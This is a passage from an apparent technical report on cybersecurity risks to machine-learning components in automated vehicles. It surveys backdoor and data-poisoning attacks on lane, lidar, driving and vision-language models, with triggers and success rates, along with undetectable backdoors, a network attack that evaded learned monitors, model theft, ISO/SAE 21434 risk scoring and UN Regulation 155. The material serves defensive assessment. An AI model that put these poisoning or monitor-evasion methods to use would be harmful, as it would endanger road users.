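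Attackers can also exploit the training software. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) targeted the routine step that shrinks camera images before training. Each altered image looked normal and was correctly labeled at full size, so a reviewer who inspected only the original files would find nothing wrong. When the software shrank the image, it became a picture of a different road with a trigger.

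Someone with access to the release process could replace the model in an update package before the manufacturer signs it.

### From traffic signs to a vehicle on the road

Early poisoning experiments related to driving used traffic signs. In a 2024 review, Fernández Llorca and colleagues list one in which a camera model misread signs that carried a trigger, and another in which poisoning only lowered accuracy. Neither experiment involved a vehicle. The reviewers knew of no real-world poisoning incident when they published.

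Han and colleagues tested a backdoor that objects on the road could trigger. The trigger was an unusual arrangement of two traffic cones, which they could not find in common traffic datasets. They added it to up to 100 of 3,626 training images, shifted the lane lines in the labels, and trained four lane detectors of different designs. They then measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes. The table gives the average angle for 50 test images with the trigger.

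| Lane detector | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, caused most of the error. An error of 20° moves a car about 3.4 metres sideways over 10 metres of travel, nearly the width of a lane. On images without the trigger, the backdoored detectors were off by 0.5° to 2.8°, about the same as the clean detectors.

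The researchers also tried the attack on a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo test vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. These drives were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack would work. A car that compared the lanes it identified with a map might also have detected the mismatch.

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used mud spots on the road or the lens as the trigger, so that the backdoor would respond to many shapes and from many viewpoints. Mud is common enough to activate such a backdoor without an attacker putting it there. This makes the backdoor more dangerous, but also more likely to be discovered in the manufacturer's road tests.

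### Backdoors in lidar detectors

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) poisoned 15% of a lidar training set, changing the labels so that cars marked with a trigger had bounding boxes of the wrong size or no box at all. Their physical trigger was a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, which they tested on about 500 real recordings from a lidar and a camera. Attacks meant to shrink the boxes succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three lidar detectors and 96% of the time against a detector that also used the camera.

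The camera images in the poisoned training data were normal, but the combined camera-lidar detector still learned to produce the wrong box whenever the trigger appeared in the lidar data. To catch this, a car would need to compare its sensors' data outside the poisoned model.

Similar signs printed on paper still set off the backdoor, with success rates of 46% to 51%. An ordinary sign on a family car might therefore set it off too, and a tester who included enough cars with such signs could find the backdoor by chance.

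Parsons and Li poisoned only 16 of 3,260 training frames and left every label correct. In simulation, the resulting detector classified 73% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars when they were marked with the trigger, a designed cluster of points. That rate overstates the evidence for a learned trigger, because a random cluster still produced a rate of 42%, and either cluster kept the detector from recognising almost any of the marked people. On a second detector, with 10% of the data poisoned, the random points worked better than the designed ones in the main test (56.5% against 47.5%).

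Their backdoor was also less hidden than most. The detector's score on clean data fell by 6.1 points, which a manufacturer could notice if it had a clean model for comparison. The designed cluster started as a ball two metres across, and an object that size would be hard to hide on a pedestrian.

### Backdoors in driving models

The trigger can also be a movement. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the recorded drives used to train driving agents in a simulator, so that an agent would suddenly turn left when two other cars performed a certain manoeuvre together. On the easiest task, the poisoned agents always reached their destination when the trigger was absent, but failed in 90% to 100% of runs when it was present, depending on the manoeuvre. On the hardest task, they failed in 56% to 100% of runs with the trigger, compared with 18% for an agent trained on clean data.

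At first, similar manoeuvres also triggered the backdoor. The researchers then added examples of such manoeuvres with the correct response, which cut false activations on the two harder tasks from 78–100% to 9–13%. A tester who tries roughly the right traffic pattern may therefore miss the backdoor. However, the agents received ready-made information about their surroundings, so the experiment does not account for the errors of a real perception system.

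In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts how a scene will develop and passes that prediction to a planner. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames but left the rider out of the next four. The model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish. In 86.2% of tests with the yellow rider, the model erased the rider from the predicted scene and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped. A clean model failed this way in 12.5% of tests. When the rider wore blue, the poisoned model failed this way in 24.6% of tests.

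The planner was trained only on clean data, so even a careful auditor would have found nothing wrong with its training set. The poisoned data had been used to train a model one step earlier. Shuai and colleagues tested one system on recorded scenes and did not measure collisions.

Vision-language models can acquire backdoors too. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that a red balloon made a model recommend sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, with false activations in 0.3%. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti in the scene with a question in a different language. Their attack succeeded 90% of the time on the larger of two models, with no false activations. Most scores on clean tasks improved, so a manufacturer that checks for backdoors by looking for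 a drop in performance would have approved the model. The study measured only the model's written answers, so the effect on driving is unknown.

Attackers may need to poison less data in future. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a study of robot arms, reports 78.2% success with 1% of the training data poisoned, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method.

### Prevention and detection

A manufacturer can try to keep poisoned examples out of training by recording where each example came from, having independent people relabel a sample, and removing suspicious data. It can also try to limit the influence of poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues tested two automatic defences. Smoothing the recorded paths of other cars cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the agent brake, but did not change the failure rate when the backdoor made the agent turn left.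 A training method that limits the influence of unusual examples and adds noise did not reduce failures.

The alternative is to examine the finished model, which is often the only option for a company that bought it. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters θ. It is fast, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. A typical version takes each possible wrong answer y* in turn and looks for the smallest pattern p that produces it in many different images:

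min over p of {average of L(f(A(p, x); θ), y*) + λ × size of p}

As before, A places the pattern in image x. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Suppose that for most classes, a pattern must cover a third of the image to make a sign classifier output that class, but a pattern covering 2% is enough for "speed limit 80". The examiner would suspect a backdoor for "speed limit 80".

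A backdoor may be impossible to remove even after it is found. Han and colleagues tried deleting rarely active parts of a lane-detection network and retraining the rest. Small deletions left the backdoor working, while large ones ruined the lane detection. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a manufacturer that finds a backdoor may have to train a new model from data it trusts.

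### Why a clean scan proves little

Suppose that one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If a model passes the scan, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to about one in 940. But that 90% detection rate would come from tests on known kinds of trigger. If the attacker uses a kind the scanner cannot detect, the chance after a pass is still about one in 100.

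A search for small image patches won't find a hidden trigger that consists of two cars driving in a certain way. Han and colleagues could not apply two well-known detection methods to a lane detector, because those methods are made for models that output classes and a lane detector outputs lines. Reese and colleagues found that techniques developed for one type of AI often fail on another.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier in a way that no efficient black-box test will detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The altered model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

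An examiner who can read the model's parameters and code might find the signature check. But for two families of simple models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even this access and the training data are not enough to detect a backdoor. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. This result does not cover the deep networks in cars, and a precise digital signature would be hard to pass through a camera looking at a dirty road sign. The practical threat to vehicles is therefore smaller than one might conclude from the theorem, but an examiner still can't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

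Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking the training process instead. The manufacturer could provide the random numbers, and the supplier could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm. This suits a supplier that only rents out computing power. It is much harder when the manufacturer is paying for the supplier's expertise and doesn't know what the algorithm should be.

### Stolen models and leaked data

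Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two ways to copy a model without its owner's consent. An attacker can feed it many inputs and record the outputs, or observe data moving between hardware components. They cite a study in which researchers stole some AI components by observing the PCI bus, which carries data between parts of a computer and is also used in automated vehicles. They knew of no report of a model stolen from a vehicle, but anyone who buys a car can spend as long as they like taking its computer apart.

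An attacker with a copy of the model has white-box access and can try thousands of sticker designs at home. In the car-park tests described earlier, attacks developed on public substitute models rarely worked on commercial cars. A stolen model would remove the need to transfer an attack from a substitute, but the sticker would still have to work at different distances and overcome the car's memory for signs. Theft would help much less with attacks on trajectory prediction, where black-box methods already work about as well as white-box ones.

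A model can also leak information about its training data. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs a scene from a lidar model. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite attacks that recovered complete training inputs when a system combined data from different users, but they consider it unclear whether anyone could extract a detailed video sequence from a driving model. Manufacturers can limit leakage by restricting the number of queries, reducing the precision of the outputs, or adding noise to the data.

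Fernández Llorca and colleagues would require a thorough audit wherever users' privacy might be at stake, but would let the company protect its own model and non-sensitive data without an outside auditor. This is sensible for financial losses, which the owner bears. But a stolen model can also endanger other road users by making evasion attacks easier. An auditor can allow for this without policing trade secrets by testing the car as though the attacker already had a copy of the model. If the manufacturer rates an attack as unlikely because its model is secret, the auditor should check how well the manufacturer protects the model.

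### A flaw that may or may not be an attack

Suppose a manufacturer buys a pedestrian detector and discovers that it misses people carrying yellow umbrellas. In the supplier's training data, several hundred such people are unlabelled. All these images came from one labelling contractor, which has since closed. Its staff may have planted a backdoor or misunderstood an instruction to skip partly hidden people, and the detector would behave the same way in either case.

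Reese and colleagues found that models also develop weaknesses like this on their own, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. They call these "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them as they would planted ones. A narrow trigger is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it deliberately. Correct labels don't rule out poisoning by the supplier either, since Parsons and Li poisoned a detector without changing any labels.

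A backdoor, as defined here, requires an attacker, so the examiner should record the umbrella problem as a flaw of unknown origin. It is still a vulnerability because anyone who learns about it can exploit it, and the manufacturer has to fix it whatever the cause.

Intent matters more for what the manufacturer does next. If the cause was a misunderstanding, correcting the labels and retraining should be enough. If it was an attack, the contractor may have planted other, undiscovered triggers. When the manufacturer can't tell which it was, the cautious course is to recheck everything the contractor labelled. This is expensive and possible only if the supplier kept records of who labelled which images.

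## How the risk of an attack is scored

No manufacturer can protect a vehicle equally well against every known attack, so engineers rate the attacks and deal with the most serious first. The ratings also influence what examiners test before approval. Engineers usually produce the ratings using the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434. An analyst rates how much harm an attack could do (impact) and how easy it would be to carry out (feasibility), then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5.

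### The steps of a TARA

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard's entire worked example, which is about headlamps that dim automatically for oncoming traffic. The analyst first defines the item, meaning the component or group of components that performs a vehicle function, and lists its assets. An asset is anything in the item worth protecting, such as the message that switches the headlamps on or off.

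For each asset, the analyst chooses the property that needs protection (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and describes a damage scenario, which is a harmful consequence for road users. For example, if the headlamp message loses its integrity, the lamps may go out during a night drive and the car may hit a tree.

A threat scenario is a possible cause of that damage, in this case a forged headlamp signal. An attack path is the series of actions that would bring the scenario about. Here the attacker breaks into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and sends malicious signals from it, and the gateway forwards them to the switch that controls the lamps.

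The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, financial loss, the operation of the vehicle and privacy. This rating depends only on the consequences, so a sophisticated attack on an unimportant function still has a low impact. The analyst also rates the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest of their ratings.

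A matrix then gives the risk value. The standard's example matrix appears in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023):

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged headlamp signal has severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. A second attack in the same example floods the network and leaves the lamps permanently dimmed. It has moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

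Finally, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid each risk by removing its source, reduce it with protective measures, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. A decision to reduce the risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain, while a decision to share or retain it leads to a cybersecurity claim, which records the reasons. An auditor looking for neglected attacks on learned components should therefore read the claims as well as the goals.

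ISO/SAE 21434 requires these steps but does not prescribe a rating method, and the matrix is only an example. Marques and colleagues rated the forged headlamp signal again using a public catalogue of attack patterns and got a risk value of 3 instead of 4.

### How points become a feasibility rating

The most detailed of the standard's example methods adds up points for five factors. The total, called the attack potential, measures the effort an attacker needs. As *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* explains, a high attack potential means low feasibility, because few attackers are capable of that much effort. The points below come from Annex G of the standard, as reproduced in Breier and Hou's *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

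| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
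| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

Elapsed time covers finding the vulnerability, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the item reflects how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs, and the window of opportunity reflects how easily the attacker can get access and for how long. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

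The scale for time has a large jump. Suppose an attack needs an expert (6 points) and restricted information (3), and scores zero on the other two factors. Increasing its duration from four weeks to five raises the total from 13 to 26, which lowers the feasibility from high to very low. Few analysts could estimate an attack's duration that precisely.

The standard's two other example methods are simpler. One is based only on the attack vector, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general method for rating software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that every attack path with physical access rates very low under both methods, however weak the component is, so its risk value is only 2 even when the impact is severe.

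An attack that alters a road sign doesn't fit these categories well, because the attacker touches the sign but not the vehicle. An analyst who classed it as physical access anyway would rate every such attack very low without examining the sign detector.

### One altered sign, scored twice

If a sticker makes an automated vehicle miss a stop sign and enter a junction without stopping, the impact is severe because people could die. The attack's feasibility depends on what the attacker has to know.

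In the first case, the attack works only if the attacker has the manufacturer's own model, which an expert must copy from the vehicle's computer using laboratory equipment. In the second case, the attacker uses a published method and a public detector to design several stickers, then tests them with a rented car until one works. The scores use the Annex G points above and are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different levels.

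| Factor | Attack needs the maker's model | Attack transfers from a public model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | strictly confidential: 11 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **very low** | **high** |
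| **Risk value (severe impact)** | **2** | **5** |

The same sticker on the same sign therefore gets either nearly the lowest risk value or the highest. Knowledge of the item accounts for 11 of the 18 points of difference between the two totals. If the analyst rated the model as confidential instead of strictly confidential, the first total would fall to 22, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

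Both paths lead to the same threat scenario, so under the standard's suggestion the higher rating applies and the risk value is 5. Breier and Hou say that one path "dominates" another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. The public-model path dominates here, so a manufacturer that spent its budget on keeping the model secret would leave that path open and the risk value unchanged.

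In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) adapted the five-factor method to score published attacks on cameras. They left out elapsed time and judged window of opportunity by the distance at which each attack had been tested. For knowledge of the item, they gave white-box attacks 11 points and black-box attacks none. Of the 14 attacks that act on the physical scene, they rated six low risk, all of them white-box, and five high risk, all of them black-box.

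This is a fair way to score the experiments as they were carried out. But researchers often assume white-box access because it makes an experiment easier, and in the car-park tests described earlier, two patterns made using public detectors worked on a commercial car. A manufacturer that copied the low ratings into its own TARA could therefore underestimate the risk from attackers who don't have white-box access.

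### Publication changes the score

Critics can object that the scheme suits learned components badly because the effort an attack requires may fall suddenly. If nobody had yet published a way to transfer sticker attacks between models, an expert might need six months to invent one, and the second attack would score 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24, which is low feasibility. Once the method and its code are public, the score drops to 8 and the risk value rises from 3 to 5, even though the car has not changed.

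The rating also depends on the scale used. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists a version that gives 10 points instead of 17 to an attack that takes up to six months. With that version, the unpublished attack would score 17 and count as medium.

The same problem arises outside machine learning. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a computer's check of its own software. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, but 11 (high feasibility) for someone who repeats the published procedure on their own unit. Smart card evaluators deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make.

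Defenders of the scheme can reply that ratings are meant to be updated. UNECE requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, and ISO/SAE (2021) list keeping up with "evolving attack methods" among the standard's aims. On this view, if a rating becomes wrong within months, the manufacturer has failed to update it, and replacing the scoring method wouldn't solve that problem.

This is a good reply about publication, if someone at the manufacturer reads the research and reopens the affected ratings. However, in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, Czekster (2025) warns that an updated threat model may be obsolete by the time the update is finished. He recommends generating threat models continuously while systems are running.

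Breier and Hou suggest a way to depend less on updates. Because vehicles may stay in service for well over a decade, they would assume that a hardware attacker can follow published instructions, even if none have been published yet. They would also give a component no credit for resisting an attack until the manufacturer has evidence that it does. Their method doesn't cover learned components, but both rules would suit those components too. A very low rating for an altered-sign attack assumes that the detector is hard to fool, so someone should test the detector before assigning that rating.

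### Success rates and judgement

Even when kept current, feasibility ratings don't measure how often an attack works. They describe how easily someone could carry it out, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* avoids the word "probability" for feasibility because nobody can compute it statistically. The missing measure hardly matters for a stolen key, which either opens the lock or doesn't, but an attack on a learned component may work on one car in three, or only in overcast weather.

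Analysts can partly account for an attack's low success rate through elapsed time. Breier and Hou do this for hardware faults that an attacker has to attempt many times, because more attempts take longer. But a sticker stays on a stop sign, and each passing automated vehicle is another attempt without further effort from the attacker. If 1,000 automated vehicles pass the sign each day and one in 200 fails to stop, five will fail each day. An analyst who added points for the low success rate would underestimate the danger.

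The effort an attack requires may also be impossible to express in a single number. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a poisoning attack on a network that classifies German road signs. They poisoned half of the training images, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing and 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no common unit for steps, time and memory, and concluded that people must interpret them separately.

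On the Annex G scale, 17 minutes on an ordinary computer would score 0 for both time and equipment. But the measurements assume the attacker already controls half of the training data, and getting that control is surely the hard part. An analyst would have to use judgement to score that difficulty under "window of opportunity".

Judgements of feasibility differ a great deal. In a 2026 risk analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of poisoning training data as high because manipulated images are easy to inject. They rated an adversarial sticker on a vehicle as medium because the attacker has to be nearby. One could just as well argue the reverse, since anyone can put up a sticker but few people can alter a manufacturer's training data. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data. They give a short reason for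 each rating instead of points, so a reader can't check which factor decided it.

Engineers in the car industry have also complained about this. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that the points method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. An examiner should therefore ask to see the points behind each total, to identify any factors that analysts disagree about and need to settle.

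### Falsified lane data at Ohio State

None of the five factors measures whether the vehicle would detect the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, Ohio State University, November 2026) examines how this omission can affect a risk assessment. The researchers falsified the lane position that a simulated vehicle received over its internal network. The attack didn't target a learned model, although five of the seven monitors tested against it were learned models.

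The attacker had recordings of normal network traffic but no design data from the manufacturer. The vehicle moved up to 1.25 metres from its intended path, exceeding the limit of 0.9 metres (half the width of the lane). It spent 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack outside that limit. The researchers had set each monitor to raise an alarm on 1% of samples in normal driving. During the attack, no monitor raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples.

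A second version of the attack used confidential design data. It moved the vehicle just as far as the first and was about as hard to detect, so the data gave the attacker no real advantage. Yet this version received 21 points and a feasibility rating of low, while the version without the data received 8 points and a rating of high. With the impact rated severe, the risk value was 3 with the data and 5 without it.

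Knowledge of the item accounts for only seven of those 13 points. The other six reflect the researchers' judgement that the simpler version also needs less time and expertise. If an analyst accepted only the change in knowledge, the total would be 14, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. The simpler version does seem riskier, but how much riskier depends on the sort of judgement that analysts disagree about.

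The researchers also tried cruder attacks, such as sending random values, replaying old data, freezing the reported position and blocking it. For each of these four, at least one monitor raised an alarm on 66% to 100% of samples. All four had a risk value of 5, the same as the attack that the monitors almost entirely missed.

The simulation was modest, with a 380-kilogram vehicle travelling at 20 km/h and three runs for each result. The attacker could already read and change messages on the network, which had no authentication. Adding authentication would be the obvious defence.

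The simulation took 1,000 samples a second, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off about ten times a second in normal driving. No car could react to every alarm, so a practical system would have to check for an unusual number of them. Over 9.6 seconds, the 2.4% alarm rate during the attack would produce about 230 alarms instead of the normal 96. Such a system might therefore detect the attack, unless alarms also tend to come in bursts during normal driving.

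### Should detectability count?

Ud din and Ahmed propose adding detection to one of the standard's example formulas for risk:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. When impact is severe and feasibility is high, I × F is 4. The risk value is then 4.91 for the attack without design data, 2.35 for the frozen-position attack and 1.00 for the blocked-data attack. The standard's formula gives all three a 5.

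This separates the attacks, but it lowers the risk score when an attack is detected, even if detection doesn't prevent the harm. In the simulation, a monitor detected the blocked data immediately, but the vehicle still went 1.02 metres off its path and stayed outside the limit for about a second. Yet the formula gives that attack the lowest possible risk. A manufacturer should claim the reduction only if it has shown that the vehicle can respond to the alarm in time, for example by stopping safely.

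The existing scheme can arguably account for detection too. A monitor is a protective measure, so the analyst can add it when treating the risk and then rate the attack path again. Avoiding the monitor may take an attacker more time and expertise, which would raise the points. This works for the crude attacks but not for the attack on lane data, which scored only 8 points and still avoided the monitors. An analyst would not have known that without testing the attack.

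A network monitor would probably not detect an altered road sign, because every message inside the car is genuine. E would be close to 1 unless the vehicle had some other check, such as comparing the camera's result with a map. Even then, the analyst would need to know how often that check catches an altered sign.

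## Which attacks on AI the threat list of UN Regulation No. 155 covers

Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, so that risk assessments don't omit obvious attacks. The list covers false messages, stolen keys and corrupted updates, but no entry mentions machine learning. Some attacks on learned components still fit an entry, while others fit badly.

### The contents of Annex 5

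The annex has three parts. Part A describes 30 threats in seven groups, with 67 examples of vulnerabilities or attack methods. Part B contains mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C contains mitigations for systems outside it, such as servers. A number links each example to a mitigation. The table shows one example and its mitigation from each group.

| Threat group | Example | Paired mitigation |
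|---|---|---|
| Back-end servers | Staff misuse their access (1.1) | Security controls against insiders (M1) |
| Communication channels | Replay of recorded messages (6.3) | Check the authenticity and integrity of messages (M10) |
| Update procedures | Manipulation of software before an update (12.3) | Secure update procedures (M16) |
| Unintended human actions | Someone tricks the owner into loading malware (15.1) | Minimal access rights for each role (M18) |
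| External connections | Infected media plugged into the vehicle (18.2) | Security controls on external interfaces (M22) |
| Vehicle data and code | Copying of proprietary software (19.1) | Access control (M7) |
| Insufficiently protected weaknesses | Short encryption keys used for too long (26.1) | Best practices in development (M23) |

Example 19.1 concerns product piracy, but it also covers the theft of a trained model. Most mitigations are a sentence or two long, and none specifies a test method or a numerical threshold.

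Manufacturers must implement every listed mitigation that is relevant to a risk they have identified. If a listed mitigation is not relevant or not sufficient, they must implement another appropriate one.

UNECE also maintains an interpretation document to help authorities apply the regulation. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations endorsed the first version in November 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155*. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum updated the references to ISO/SAE 21434 in 2022 and added the results of workshops among approval authorities in 2023. A 2024 amendment extended the guidance to motorcycles and other light vehicles.

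### A false satellite signal

Example 4.1 in the regulation's threat list is the spoofing of messages by impersonation, explicitly including satellite positioning messages. Its mitigation, M10, requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives.

A receiver can't verify the authenticity of the ordinary civilian GPS signal, because the signal is unsigned. Even if it were signed, an attacker could record it and rebroadcast it slightly later. The receiver calculates its position from arrival times, so a genuine message that arrives late can still produce a false position. Comparing the calculated position with motion sensors and a map would help more.

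SAE International objected to this example at a UNECE meeting in January 2023. Its expert accepted that authentication might be a good solution but didn't want UNECE to list the example before the technology was widely available in production vehicles. According to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the British expert replied that the regulation didn't mandate any technology. The SAE expert agreed that the text didn't, but warned that an example could become a requirement in practice and said this had already happened to a supplier.

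UNECE changed the wording in Supplement 2, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 4 March 2024 and describes as improving the explanations and examples for spoofing. The supplement replaced the example of radio messages between vehicles driving in a platoon with messages about vehicles' positions and planned manoeuvres. It kept satellite messages and M10 on the list but did not add altered signs or false sensor echoes.

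### A false lidar echo

Two entries could cover a laser pulse that makes a lidar report a nonexistent object. One of them, example 16.3, is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", and a false pulse does interfere with a sensor. But the entry belongs to the group on external connections, and its mitigation (M20) is to apply security controls to systems that have remote access. M20 wouldn't stop the pulse, because the attacker doesn't log in to the lidar.

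Example 32.1 is a better match. It includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for instance by using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which measures magnetic fields. The magnet gives a working sensor a false physical signal, much as the laser does. However, the mitigation (M9) is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and the laser attacks described earlier needed no access to the car. Part B also repeats only the part of the example about added hardware.

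More useful measures resemble mitigations that UNECE lists for other threats. Pulse fingerprinting, for example, follows the idea behind M10 by checking the authenticity of echoes, though it did little to stop injected points in the earlier tests. In Annex 5, UNECE also notes that "correlating the data from different sources of information" could mitigate manipulation of sensor data, but the note accompanies examples such as a falsified mileage, so an examiner who looked up only 16.3 and 32.1 would miss it.

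### An altered road sign

No entry in the threat list is a good fit for a stop sign with an adversarial sticker. The sign might count as "an unreliable or untrusted source" of information (6.1), but that example concerns communication channels. Its mitigation is again M10, verifying the authenticity of messages, which does not help because a road sign sends no messages.

Example 32.1 doesn't fit well either. The magnet in that example makes the sensor measure incorrectly, whereas the camera records the altered sign correctly and the model then misreads it. A generous examiner might still accept that 32.1 applies, since the attacker has manipulated what the sensor collects. But M9 would be useless, because nobody has gained unauthorised access to the vehicle.

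A manufacturer could also treat the misreading as a software bug (28.1). This classification would be the most helpful, because the mitigation includes "cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage", and testers could try altered signs. But the detector's code may be exactly what its programmers intended. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider adversarial examples inherent to how AI works, not a bug. They also report that many AI engineers see evasion more as a performance issue than a security problem. Engineers who take that view may leave altered signs out of the cybersecurity risk assessment.

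### A poisoned model from a supplier

Example 27.1 covers hardware or software that is "engineered to enable an attack" or that fails to meet design criteria for stopping one. This clearly includes a detector in which the supplier has planted a backdoor. The example applies less directly when an outsider has poisoned an honest supplier's data, but the manufacturer still receives compromised software.

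The mitigation is to follow cybersecurity best practices in development (M23). For a learned component, this could mean recording where the training images came from, relabelling a sample and scanning the finished model for triggers. But a manufacturer could sincerely believe that it had complied after only reviewing the code and signing the model file, which would leave the backdoor in place.

The separate rules on supplier risk add some protection, but they get weaker further down the supply chain. In the 2022 version of the interpretation document, UNECE accepts that manufacturers have difficulty imposing requirements beyond their second tier of suppliers. If a carmaker buys a perception unit from one company, which licenses the detector from another, which hires a contractor to label images, the contractor is in the third tier. The carmaker's requirements may therefore not reach the people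 best placed to poison the labels.

### The argument that the list leaves a gap

From these cases, a critic could argue as follows:

1. Examiners work from the list in Annex 5.
2. The list names neither adversarial inputs nor training data.
3. Attacks that use them may therefore go unexamined.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Under the interpretation document, the authority or technical service "shall refer to Annex 5" when it judges the manufacturer's risk assessment. Under the Italian criteria, technical services are also to pay particular attention to the annex when they choose which physical tests to repeat. SAE's account of the supplier suggests that people in the industry treat even the examples as requirements. None of this shows that examiners ignore everything outside the annex.

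The second premise is literally true, but it matters less for poisoning than for evasion. Entry 27.1 gives an examiner a reason to ask about a supplier's model, even though it doesn't mention training data. No entry gives an examiner as clear a reason to ask about stickers on road signs.

The conclusion is only that the attacks may go unexamined. Fernández Llorca and colleagues similarly say that vehicle cybersecurity standards in general may not necessarily apply to AI.

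### "Any other relevant risk"

The best answer to this argument is paragraph 7.3.3 of the regulation, which requires an exhaustive risk assessment that covers the threats in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk". The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not perform one. UNECE calls Part A a "baseline", so an assessment that covers only the listed threats is incomplete. Researchers have published physical attacks on sign recognition since 2018, so a manufacturer of automated vehicles could hardly claim that they were unknown.

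The regulation is better read as covering altered signs. A manufacturer could object that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and the attacker has touched only a metal sign. But UNECE lists holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, which involves no hacking in the usual sense either, and the definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to cover attacks that use altered signs.

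The regulation therefore doesn't exclude attacks on learned components, but what examiners will look at in practice is not fully settled, because the manufacturer first decides which unlisted risks are relevant. Even for listed threats, the interpretation document allows ratings such as "not relevant" or "negligible", and a manufacturer may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation.

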